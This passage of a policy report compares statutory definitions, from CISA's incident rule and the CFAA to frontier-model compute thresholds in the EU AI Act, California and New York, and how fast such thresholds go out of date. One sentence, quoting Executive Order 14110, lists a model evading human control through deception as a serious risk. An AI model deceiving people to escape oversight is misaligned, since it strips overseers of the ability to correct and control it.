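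CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organisations and produce 210,525 reports by 2033, fewer than one per organisation. It put the total cost at $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion. Industry's largest cost would be learning what the rule requires, ahead of keeping records and sending reports. A broad definition therefore imposes costs even on companies that never have an incident.

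CISA's evidence only partly supports the size test. CISA cites annual studies by Verizon, a telecommunications company, in which organisations with more than 1,000 employees accounted for 23.5% of incidents one year and 41% the next, although they make up about 0.1% of US companies with employees. This is good evidence that attackers favour very large organisations, but little evidence about companies with 150 employees or $5 million in revenue, which the test would cover in some industries. CISA also argues that large companies are better at noticing attacks. If so, the Verizon figures partly reflect better detection rather than more attacks.

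### Which incidents would count

A "cyber incident" is an event that actually jeopardises an information system, or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on it, without lawful authority. Under the proposal it becomes substantial if it leads to any one of four effects:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organisation's systems;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations;
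- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods or services;
- unauthorised access to its systems or non-public information through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider, or through a compromised supply chain.

The cause is irrelevant for the first three effects. CISA refused to list methods of attack because it could list only those it already knew about, and one purpose of the reports is to reveal new ones. It also rejected requests to limit reporting to "critical" systems, because a company would then have to decide in advance which of its systems were critical, and might decide wrongly. This definition is technology-neutral, and the reasoning applies quite well to AI, since a regulator that wants to learn about unfamiliar failures should not define them by the failures it has already seen.

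CISA's proposal gives examples rather than figures like the EU's 30 minutes or €500,000. An attack that keeps customers out of a service for an extended period would typically count. One that takes a public website down for a few minutes typically would not, unless the website is the product, as with a webmail provider. Persistent access by an intruder would typically count as a substantial loss of confidentiality, a case the European Commission had to cover with an open-ended clause. These examples help clarify the definition, but they appear in the explanation that accompanies the rule, not in the definition itself.

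The draft text and CISA's reading of it differ most on business disruption. The text covers "a disruption", without saying how serious it must be. CISA says it is appropriate to "read into" the text some level of significance, and asked the public whether to add a word such as "significant". For access through a supplier, however, CISA treats the absence of such a word as deliberate. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders hid malicious code in a software update that thousands of organisations installed. The attack did large harm to the country, even though the harm to any one organisation could be small. That is a sensible reason to treat supplier access differently, but a company could not have guessed it from the definition alone.

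### Objections to the breadth, and CISA's answers

Companies have objected to the scope of the rule since CISA first asked for views in 2022. Some said it should apply only to owners and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA replied that Congress could have used the definition of critical infrastructure in the directive it cited, but chose a wider phrase, an entity "in a critical infrastructure sector". This is a fair reading of the text, though after *Loper Bright* a court would decide the point for itself.

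Others opposed any size test, because a large company is not necessarily a critical one. CISA agreed with the premise but argued that reports from less critical companies would still reveal new methods of attack in time to warn others. Several commenters suggested covering every organisation with 50 or more employees, close to the threshold in NIS2, rather than narrowing the rule.

CISA connected the two definitions by arguing that the number of reports depends on both who must report and which incidents they must report. Because Congress had restricted the incidents, CISA thought it important to interpret broadly who must report, so that it would still receive enough data to identify trends. When a legislature narrows one definition and lets an agency settle another, the agency may use that freedom to make up for the narrow definition.

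The same complaints came up at CISA's public meetings in June 2026. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) report in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that many participants wanted to drop the size test, and several warned that the definition of an incident would flood CISA with reports of little value. CISA had maintained in 2024 that the statutory minimum was high enough to prevent this. At the meetings, it repeatedly asked speakers for specific wording and objective criteria, but did not promise to narrow either definition. Few critics of a broad definition propose a better one, and a regulator of frontier AI should expect the same.

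Another complaint is that the proposed rule overlaps with existing ones. CISA counted more than three dozen federal reporting requirements already in effect. The Act lets a company skip a report to CISA if it has sent a substantially similar one to another agency that has an agreement with CISA, but the proposal did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has since said "a lot of attention" went into making the final rule fit existing requirements.

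### A rule that missed its deadlines

Congress gave CISA two years to publish a proposal and another 18 months to finish the rule. The main dates are as follows.

- **15 March 2022:** CIRCIA becomes law.
- **4 April 2024:** CISA publishes the proposal, almost three weeks late.
- **August 2025:** The government's regulatory agenda moves the final rule to May 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025).
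- **October 2025:** The statutory deadline for the final rule passes.
- **June 2026:** CISA holds the public meetings, having also missed the May target.
- **3 July 2026:** A new regulatory agenda sets September as the target.
- **1 October 2026:** The final rule goes to the White House for review.
- **10 November 2026:** The rule is still pending there, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

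White House review can take up to 90 days, so it could last until the end of December. The text sent for review is not public, and the law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that it was unclear how much CISA had changed the proposal. The final scope of the law is therefore unknown, and the estimate of 316,244 organisations applies only to the 2024 proposal.

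Some of the delay had little to do with definitions. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) mentions scheduling problems caused by a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA also had a harder task than the European Commission, because it had to decide who was covered across 16 sectors. The Commission took 21 months to set figures for a limited group of digital companies that the legislature had already decided to cover.

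Even so, the comparison shows a weakness in how Congress drafted the Act. If the Commission had missed its deadline under NIS2, the directive's own wording could still have applied. CIRCIA has no such default, so companies have no duties until the rule takes effect, and CISA faced no penalty for missing its deadline. If a frontier AI statute delegated its central definition in the same way, several generations of models could be released before it covered any of them. Congress could avoid this by writing a rough definition into the statute that applies until the agency replaces it.

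### "Protected computer" and *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, uses a broad term that no agency has the power to adjust. Congress passed the core of the act in 1986 to cover a limited class of "federal interest" computers, mostly those used by the government and banks, and crimes involving computers in more than one state. In 1996 Congress replaced that term with "protected computer", which includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication.

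That phrase uses the standard wording for the limits of Congress's power over the economy and doesn't mention any technology. As more machines went online, it came to cover nearly all of them. Congress widened the wording a little in 2001 and 2008, but the internet probably extended the law more than either amendment did. The Supreme Court has since observed that the Act's ban on taking information without authority covers at least all computers that connect to the internet.

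The definition of "computer" grew similarly. It covers any high-speed device that processes data, except typewriters, hand-held calculators and similar devices. In *United States v. Mitra* (2005), a student who had interfered with a city's emergency radio system argued that a radio system was not a computer. The appeals court disagreed. It said the statute's scope grows as more devices gain built-in intelligence, and that Congress has to fix the statute if this goes too far. Another appeals court held in 2011 that a basic mobile phone used only for calls and text messages met the definition.

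Because almost every computer was protected, the law's limits depended on what it forbade people to do. One offence is obtaining information from a computer by exceeding "authorized access". Courts disagreed for years about whether this included people who were allowed to use a system but used it for a forbidden purpose. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant in Georgia who took money to search a licence-plate database. The search broke his department's rules, but he had valid credentials.

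The Supreme Court ruled for the sergeant by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, not by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. The majority relied mainly on the text, but added that the government's interpretation would make it a crime for employees to send a personal email or read the news on a work computer against company policy. That consequence would have been far less alarming when the law covered few computers.

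The Court narrowed the conduct that the Act forbids and left the definition of "protected computer" unchanged. The ruling came 35 years after the Act was passed in 1986, and it did not settle whether a limit on access must be technical, like a password, or can also come from a contract or policy. A broad statutory term can therefore keep up with technology without amendment, but correcting it when it becomes over-inclusive is slow and depends on a suitable case reaching the courts. Judges may also be less willing to narrow a frontier AI law, because its duties would be mainly civil and would fall on a few large companies, whereas ordinary people can go to prison for violating the Act.

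### "Critical software"

President Biden used a much faster method after the SolarWinds attack. In Executive Order 14028, of 12 May 2021, he directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to define "critical software" within 45 days. The order listed what the definition had to reflect, including the level of access the software needs, how other software depends on it, and the potential harm if it is compromised.

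NIST held a workshop, collected position papers and published its definition on 25 June, a day early. Software is critical if it has at least one of five attributes, or directly depends on a component that does:

- it is designed to run with elevated privileges or to manage privileges;
- it has direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources;
- it is designed to control access to data or to operational technology, meaning systems that run physical equipment;
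- it performs a function critical to trust;
- it operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

NIST added a preliminary list of 11 categories, including operating systems, web browsers and identity management software. All three also appear in the Cyber Resilience Act's list of important products, which suggests experts can agree on such functions fairly well. The definition is technology-neutral. An AI agent that runs with administrator rights on a government network would meet it, although NIST was not writing about AI agents.

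Because the definition was broad, NIST recommended applying it in phases, beginning with software installed on an organisation's own systems and leaving cloud services for later. In August 2021 the White House budget office gave federal agencies 60 days to identify their critical software and a year to apply NIST's security measures to it. Phasing separates what counts as critical from what to deal with first, so the definition does not have to be narrowed to fit limited resources.

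NIST could move quickly because the order concerned software that the government itself buys and uses. NIST did not need notice and comment, and no company faced a penalty if its product met the definition, so suppliers had less reason to fight over the wording than they do under CIRCIA. A later president can revoke or rewrite an executive order, which makes this kind of definition easy to update but equally easy to lose. NIST's work is good evidence that a technical agency can write a functional definition quickly when it has clear criteria, but weak evidence that it could do so for binding duties on frontier developers.

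### "Material" incidents

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, uses the older and vaguer term "material". Under rules it adopted in July 2023, a listed company must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The term's meaning comes from court decisions such as *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important.

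The SEC declined to add a financial threshold. A company must consider the effects on its reputation and customer relationships as well as the direct cost, and a loss that would ruin a small company might not matter to shareholders in a large one. The EU's €500,000 threshold is not adjusted for size among the largest cloud providers. The disadvantage of the SEC's approach is that the company first judges its own case, and its decision starts the four-day clock. The SEC therefore requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering an incident.

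Early filings suggest that companies responded to the uncertainty by disclosing too much. In January 2024, Microsoft used the form's section for material incidents to report that Russian state hackers had entered its corporate email. It said the attack had not materially affected its operations and that it had yet to determine the financial effect. Other companies made similar filings. In May 2024, a senior SEC official asked companies to use a different section for incidents that were immaterial or not yet assessed, so that investors could tell which incidents were material. The correction took a few months and did not change the definition.

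Leaving the judgement to the company works tolerably well here because others can check it. Investors can sue over misleading statements, and the SEC can fine companies, as it did in October 2024 when it penalised four technology companies for playing down how the SolarWinds attack had affected them. Companies also have decades of court decisions on materiality to guide them. If a law let developers judge for themselves whether a model was "frontier", they would have no such decisions to guide them at first, and outsiders would often lack the information to challenge their judgement, particularly before the model's release.

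## How do existing AI laws define frontier models, and which parts can be changed without new legislation?

The EU, California and New York all use training compute to identify frontier models. Under the EU's AI Act, training with more than 10^25 FLOP is evidence that a model is highly capable, which the developer can dispute. California and New York instead define frontier models by a threshold of 10^26 operations. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation, but no state agency has been given the same power over the American one, although two earlier US texts would have allowed something similar.

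### Which models the EU treats as general-purpose

The AI Act requires providers of any "general-purpose AI model" to keep technical documentation and have a policy on copyright, among other things. It adds duties only for providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's nearest equivalent to a frontier model.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. This functional definition contains no number, but the Commission added one in guidelines released on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model meets the guidelines' "indicative criterion" if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into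 images or video. By the usual formula, that is enough compute to train a model with one billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens.

The criterion is only indicative, so a model can meet it and still fall outside the definition. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute it took to train, and neither is one that generates songs but needs the user to write the lyrics. Both examples come from *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, which also notes that the Commission's draft set the criterion at 10^22 FLOP and had no test of what the model can produce.

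The European Commission raised the number tenfold between the April 2025 draft of its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* and the final version, in under three months and without needing anyone's consent. Like the Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the guidelines are "not legally binding", but they will guide enforcement.

### How the 10^25 presumption works

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition changes as the technology advances, without amendment, but it is very hard to apply. Read strictly, it would cover only the most capable model in the world and any that match it, and a model could drop out of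 the category as soon as a competitor released a better one.

A training-compute threshold makes the definition workable. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total (European Commission, *Article 51*).

1. The developer estimates the model's training compute in advance.
2. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it.
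3. It may argue in the notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of the model's specific characteristics. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers this.
4. The Commission accepts the argument, or rejects it if the evidence is too thin, in which case the model stays in the category.

The presumption would apply to the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier, but its developer would have a reasonable case for an exception if the model performed far below the current leaders. That case has to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). However, the word "exceptionally" suggests that the legislators expected few such cases to succeed. If most models above the threshold were ordinary, the Commission would have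 to grant exceptions routinely or leave many models in a category that no longer fits them.

A model can also have high-impact capabilities below the threshold. A developer that matched the world's best models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would in principle have to notify the Commission, even though no presumption applied. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares US and EU definitions and describes the EU threshold as sufficient but not necessary for coverage. It is right that the threshold is not necessary, but calling it sufficient goes slightly too far, since a developer can rebut the presumption.

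Below the threshold, someone has to measure capabilities directly. The Act requires "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, but does not name any. A proposal in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's research centre published in 2025, would combine scores from several benchmarks into one measure and compare it with a reference model's score. The enforcement authority would choose the reference model, and so determine how far behind the most capable models a model can be and still count.

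### What counts towards the total

Under recital 111 of the AI Act, a model's total computation includes the computation used for every activity meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Synthetic data is text or other material that one model produces so that another can learn from it, and producing it can take a lot of computation. The California and New York laws also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but they do not mention synthetic data. A developer might therefore calculate different totals for the same model under EU and California law.

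The US laws are also wider because they count "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act counts only floating-point operations. Chips can do some AI calculations with whole numbers, so developers have less room to avoid the US thresholds by changing the number format.

Companies often modify models that somebody else trained, and the Act does not say when a modified model becomes a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25. Very few companies will do that, so in practice the original developer has nearly all the duties. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines also count a smaller or more efficient variant as general-purpose if the larger model behind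 it met the test.

### Designation

The Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, that a particular model has systemic risk. To do so, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The criteria are in an annex. The first four, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are technical: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The rest concern benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools, the model's reach in the EU market, and its number of registered users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

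This category is broader than the usual idea of a frontier model because a model's reach can qualify it. A cheap model well behind the leaders in ability could qualify if half of Europe's companies had built it into their products. The authority can correct a numerical rule that misses something important, as with small but essential companies under NIS2.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model under Annex XIII yet, so this part of the definition has little or no track record.

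### What the Commission can change, and what it has changed

The Commission can use delegated acts to amend the 10^25 threshold, add benchmarks and indicators, and update the criteria in Annex XIII. It cannot change the definitions of "general-purpose AI model" and "high-impact capabilities". Similarly, in the Cyber Resilience Act, the legislature set the basic concept and the criteria and left the Commission to maintain the lists.

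Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, taking account of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. In practice, the Commission judges when a change is necessary. It also interprets this power broadly. Its Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) suggests that it could add thresholds as well as adjust the existing one. An extra threshold, perhaps a lower one for models trained mainly on biological data, would fit the text fairly well. Replacing compute with another measure would be harder to justify as an amendment to a threshold.

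Under Recital 111, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, any new thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. This gives the Commission a legal reason to change a threshold that predicts these poorly, and critics a basis for arguing that it should have done so.

Governments and experts have been asking for the threshold to be changed since at least mid-2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review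 of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on MLex's account of an internal note. The criteria for systemic risk were among the items the Commission had put off.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

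The legislature itself could have changed the threshold in 2026, when it amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but it left Article 51 alone. The amendments were made mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, and no later change had come to light by early December. The 10^23 criterion in the guidelines also appears to be unchanged since July 2025.

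The Commission has not used its power over the Cyber Resilience Act's product lists either, but it had little reason to. For the AI Act's threshold, governments and experts have asked for a revision, and the Commission's work plan included a review. Some caution is understandable. The governments that pushed hardest wanted relief for domestic companies, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is, and a provider with a harmless model can at least argue for an exception until the threshold changes. Still, more than two years after the AI Act came into force, the Commission had never changed the threshold.

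### Executive Order 14110 let an agency choose the measure

The first US definition gave an agency more freedom than any AI law now in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against such uses.

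Developers could not reliably tell from this wording whether they had to report, so the order required the Commerce Department to define "the set of technical conditions" that would trigger reporting and to update them regularly. Commerce did not have to use compute and could have chosen benchmark scores, the type of training data or a combination of measures.

Until Commerce acted, a placeholder definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The lower figure reflected a worry that a fairly small specialised model could help somebody design a pathogen. The placeholder allowed reporting to begin immediately, which was not possible under CIRCIA.

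In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that kept the 10^26 threshold for general models. It never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The order shows how a drafter can combine a functional definition, a temporary number and a power to replace that number. But it lasted only 15 months, which was too short to show whether an agency would have kept the definition up to date.

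### SB 1047 tried two ways to keep up

California's legislature worked on the same problem in 2024, in SB 1047. The version the state Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well on commonly used benchmarks as a model trained above that threshold in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that this second clause was meant to catch models that reached the same abilities with less compute.

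The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the best ones at the time, so the standard rises as the technology improves. The clause in SB 1047 compared a model with the technology of 2024, so its standard would have stayed the same while ordinary models caught up. A fixed standard makes sense if the legislature believes that a certain level of ability is dangerous in any model, but if the aim is to regulate only the frontier, the clause would soon have covered far too many models.

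The bill also required developers to compare their models with a class that may have been empty. According to the same paper, the most capable models at the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer.

After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the legislature removed the performance clause and added a cost threshold. The final version covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

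The performance clause in one version added models that the compute threshold would miss, while the cost clause in the other removed models that it would catch unnecessarily. The cost clause would have raised the effective threshold automatically as computing got cheaper, regardless of what the models could do. For example, if 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price then halved, a developer could perform nearly twice as many operations without being covered.

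The final bill also delegated part of the definition to the state's Government Operations Agency, which would have set the compute thresholds for new and fine-tuned models from January 2027. If the agency had not adopted a regulation by then, the original compute thresholds would have continued to apply. The agency could not have changed the $100 million threshold, because that was in the statute. It also could not have switched to another measure, which the executive order had allowed Commerce to do.

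Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones could be equally dangerous.

### California's SB 53 fixes the number and schedules advice

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It is less flexible than the bill he had vetoed and, like that bill, covers only very large models. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and the definition includes no cost test or performance clause. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A specialised biology model would probably fall outside this definition whatever its size, although Executive Order 14110 had set a lower threshold for such models.

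The law defines two classes of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has started to train one and intends to use enough computation to pass the threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Only large ones must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The revenue test doesn't count money raised from investors, so a new company could spend billions on training and still have only the lighter duties.

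The compute threshold alone decides whether a model is covered. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not covered, even if it is the best in the world, and no authority can designate it. The developer of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations cannot have it exempted by showing that it performs poorly. This is much simpler than the EU's arrangement, but it makes mistakes much harder to correct.

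SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Under the text, available in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14*, "frontier model" should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced frontier developers. SB 53 therefore contains a functional definition of frontier AI, but it appears only in the instructions to the reviewers and does not affect who the law covers.

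The department must also take several practical matters into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, with alignment to any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government;
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that they will be covered;
- how simple it is to decide whether a model or developer is covered;
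- whether somebody other than the developer can verify the answer.

The third item on the list is a statutory version of the first of the five tests, and the last item is a useful addition to those tests. Outsiders can easily look up a public company's revenue, but they generally have to estimate how much compute it used. The list does not cover how easily a developer could avoid the definition.

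The department sends its recommendations to the legislature, which can ignore them. The Commission's reviews of NIS2 have the same weakness.

### New York moved closer to California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a more complicated definition. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. It also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs, a process called distillation, if the computation for the smaller model cost more than $5 million.

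The governor signed the Act on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, gives all three dates. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the whole definition with California's, including the 10^26 threshold, the $500 million revenue test and the three-part description of a foundation model. It removed the clause on distillation, so a highly capable small model made from a large one would count only if its own training took more than 10^26 operations.

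Because the definitions match, companies can make one calculation for both states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also brought New York's penalties closer to California's. But because both definitions use 10^26, both will be wrong if that number turns out to be a bad choice.

Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, which is broader than the firm's description of the Act as applying to developers who make their models available there. A model that a company trained and used only inside its New York offices would seem to be covered. Accredited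 universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

New York can change what developers must report under the Act more easily than it can change which developers are covered. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act. The office can make rules to implement it and may consider additional reporting requirements, but the text gives the office no express power to change the compute threshold or the revenue figure. It could probably clarify how to count operations, for example by deciding whether synthetic data is included. From January 2028, it must also publish a yearly report that includes any recommended updates to the law.

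The office will also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed the disclosure statement the Act requires. The EU's list names models instead of companies, which reflects the greater weight that the EU's law gives to models.

### Other proposals

Illinois legislators have taken up their own frontier AI measure, SB 315. Federal proposals include a draft called the Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and a Senate draft reported in September 2026. None of the federal proposals has become law, and any bill the current Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

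A federal definition could affect California even if Congress left state laws in place. The Department of Technology would have to recommend bringing SB 53 into line with that definition, as far as this was consistent with the state law's purposes. The legislature would still have to vote on the change.

### Who can change the number

The US definitions became less adaptable over time. Executive Order 14110 let an agency choose what to measure, the final SB 1047 let an agency change only the numerical threshold, and SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act let an agency only recommend changes. The table compares these texts with the EU's rules as they stood in early December 2026.

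| Text | What triggers coverage | Role of the number | Who can change the number | Has anyone changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Rebuttable presumption | The Commission, by delegated act | No |
| EU guidelines: general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, images or video | Indicative only | The Commission, by revising its guidelines | Raised from 10^22 before the final version; no later change known |
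| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Decisive | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | No; first advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Decisive | The legislature, with yearly advice from 2028 | The legislature dropped the cost test in March 2026 but kept 10^26 |
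| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data, until Commerce set its own conditions | Decisive for reporting | The Commerce Department | No; Commerce proposed a rule but never finished it |
| California SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, with a lower threshold for fine-tuning | Decisive, together with the cost | A state agency for compute from 2027; the legislature for cost | Never in force |

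## How quickly does a training-compute threshold go out of date?

Both of the main compute thresholds date from 2023. Legislators had practical reasons to choose compute, and Ansari (2026) lists three in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Training is detectable because it needs data centres that use a lot of power. It is excludable because governments can restrict who buys the chips. It is also quantifiable, so a developer can calculate its total before training, whereas a test score requires a model to test.

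Nobody outside the company can check a model's training compute very well. Ansari points out that the EU and US rules rely on figures reported by developers, which no independent technical method can verify. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, often has to infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tried this on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. That error would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

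### More models pass the threshold

When President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, no model on the market had used that much training compute. The first to do so in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, which used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

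These projections assume that the compute of the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. They vary with investment and the number of competing developers. If spending on the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion, 61 models would pass the threshold by 2030, compared with 528 in a boom. The projections count only "notable" models with their own training run, so ten products built on one model count once.

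Epoch AI's public list of models has 33 at or above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that might be. Only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so today's totals are almost certainly higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

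The threshold also becomes less selective as the largest models grow. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025. With Grok-3 as the 2025 baseline, the largest models would use nearly 5 × 10^29 FLOP, so a model could use several thousand times less compute than the largest and still count as "frontier" in California.

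Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, calls the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. Maldonado also counts Illinois among the states whose frontier AI statutes now use the 10^26 threshold, so a third legislature would have to correct the number. The burden is probably smaller than one would infer from the model counts, because a few companies release most of the largest models and can reuse much of their compliance work.

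### The same capability needs less compute

Better algorithms and better data let developers reach a given capability with less training compute. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, a model from 2020, but does far better on a standard test of academic knowledge.

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor r each year, then

compute needed after t years = starting compute ÷ r^t

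If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and r is 3, it will take 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in three years. It will drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1, years. A developer could then match a model that the American laws cover today without triggering even the stricter European presumption.

A threefold fall is close to the usual older estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5-fold. But these estimates mostly miss improvements in the later stages of training, which have mattered a great deal since 2024. Anson Ho tries to include them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Ho's best guess is a tenfold fall each year,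 with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Yearly fall | Basis | Compute needed after three years | Time until it drops below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | Older estimates | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's range | 8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

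At the tenfold rate, the requirement would fall after three years to 10^23 FLOP, the figure the European Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

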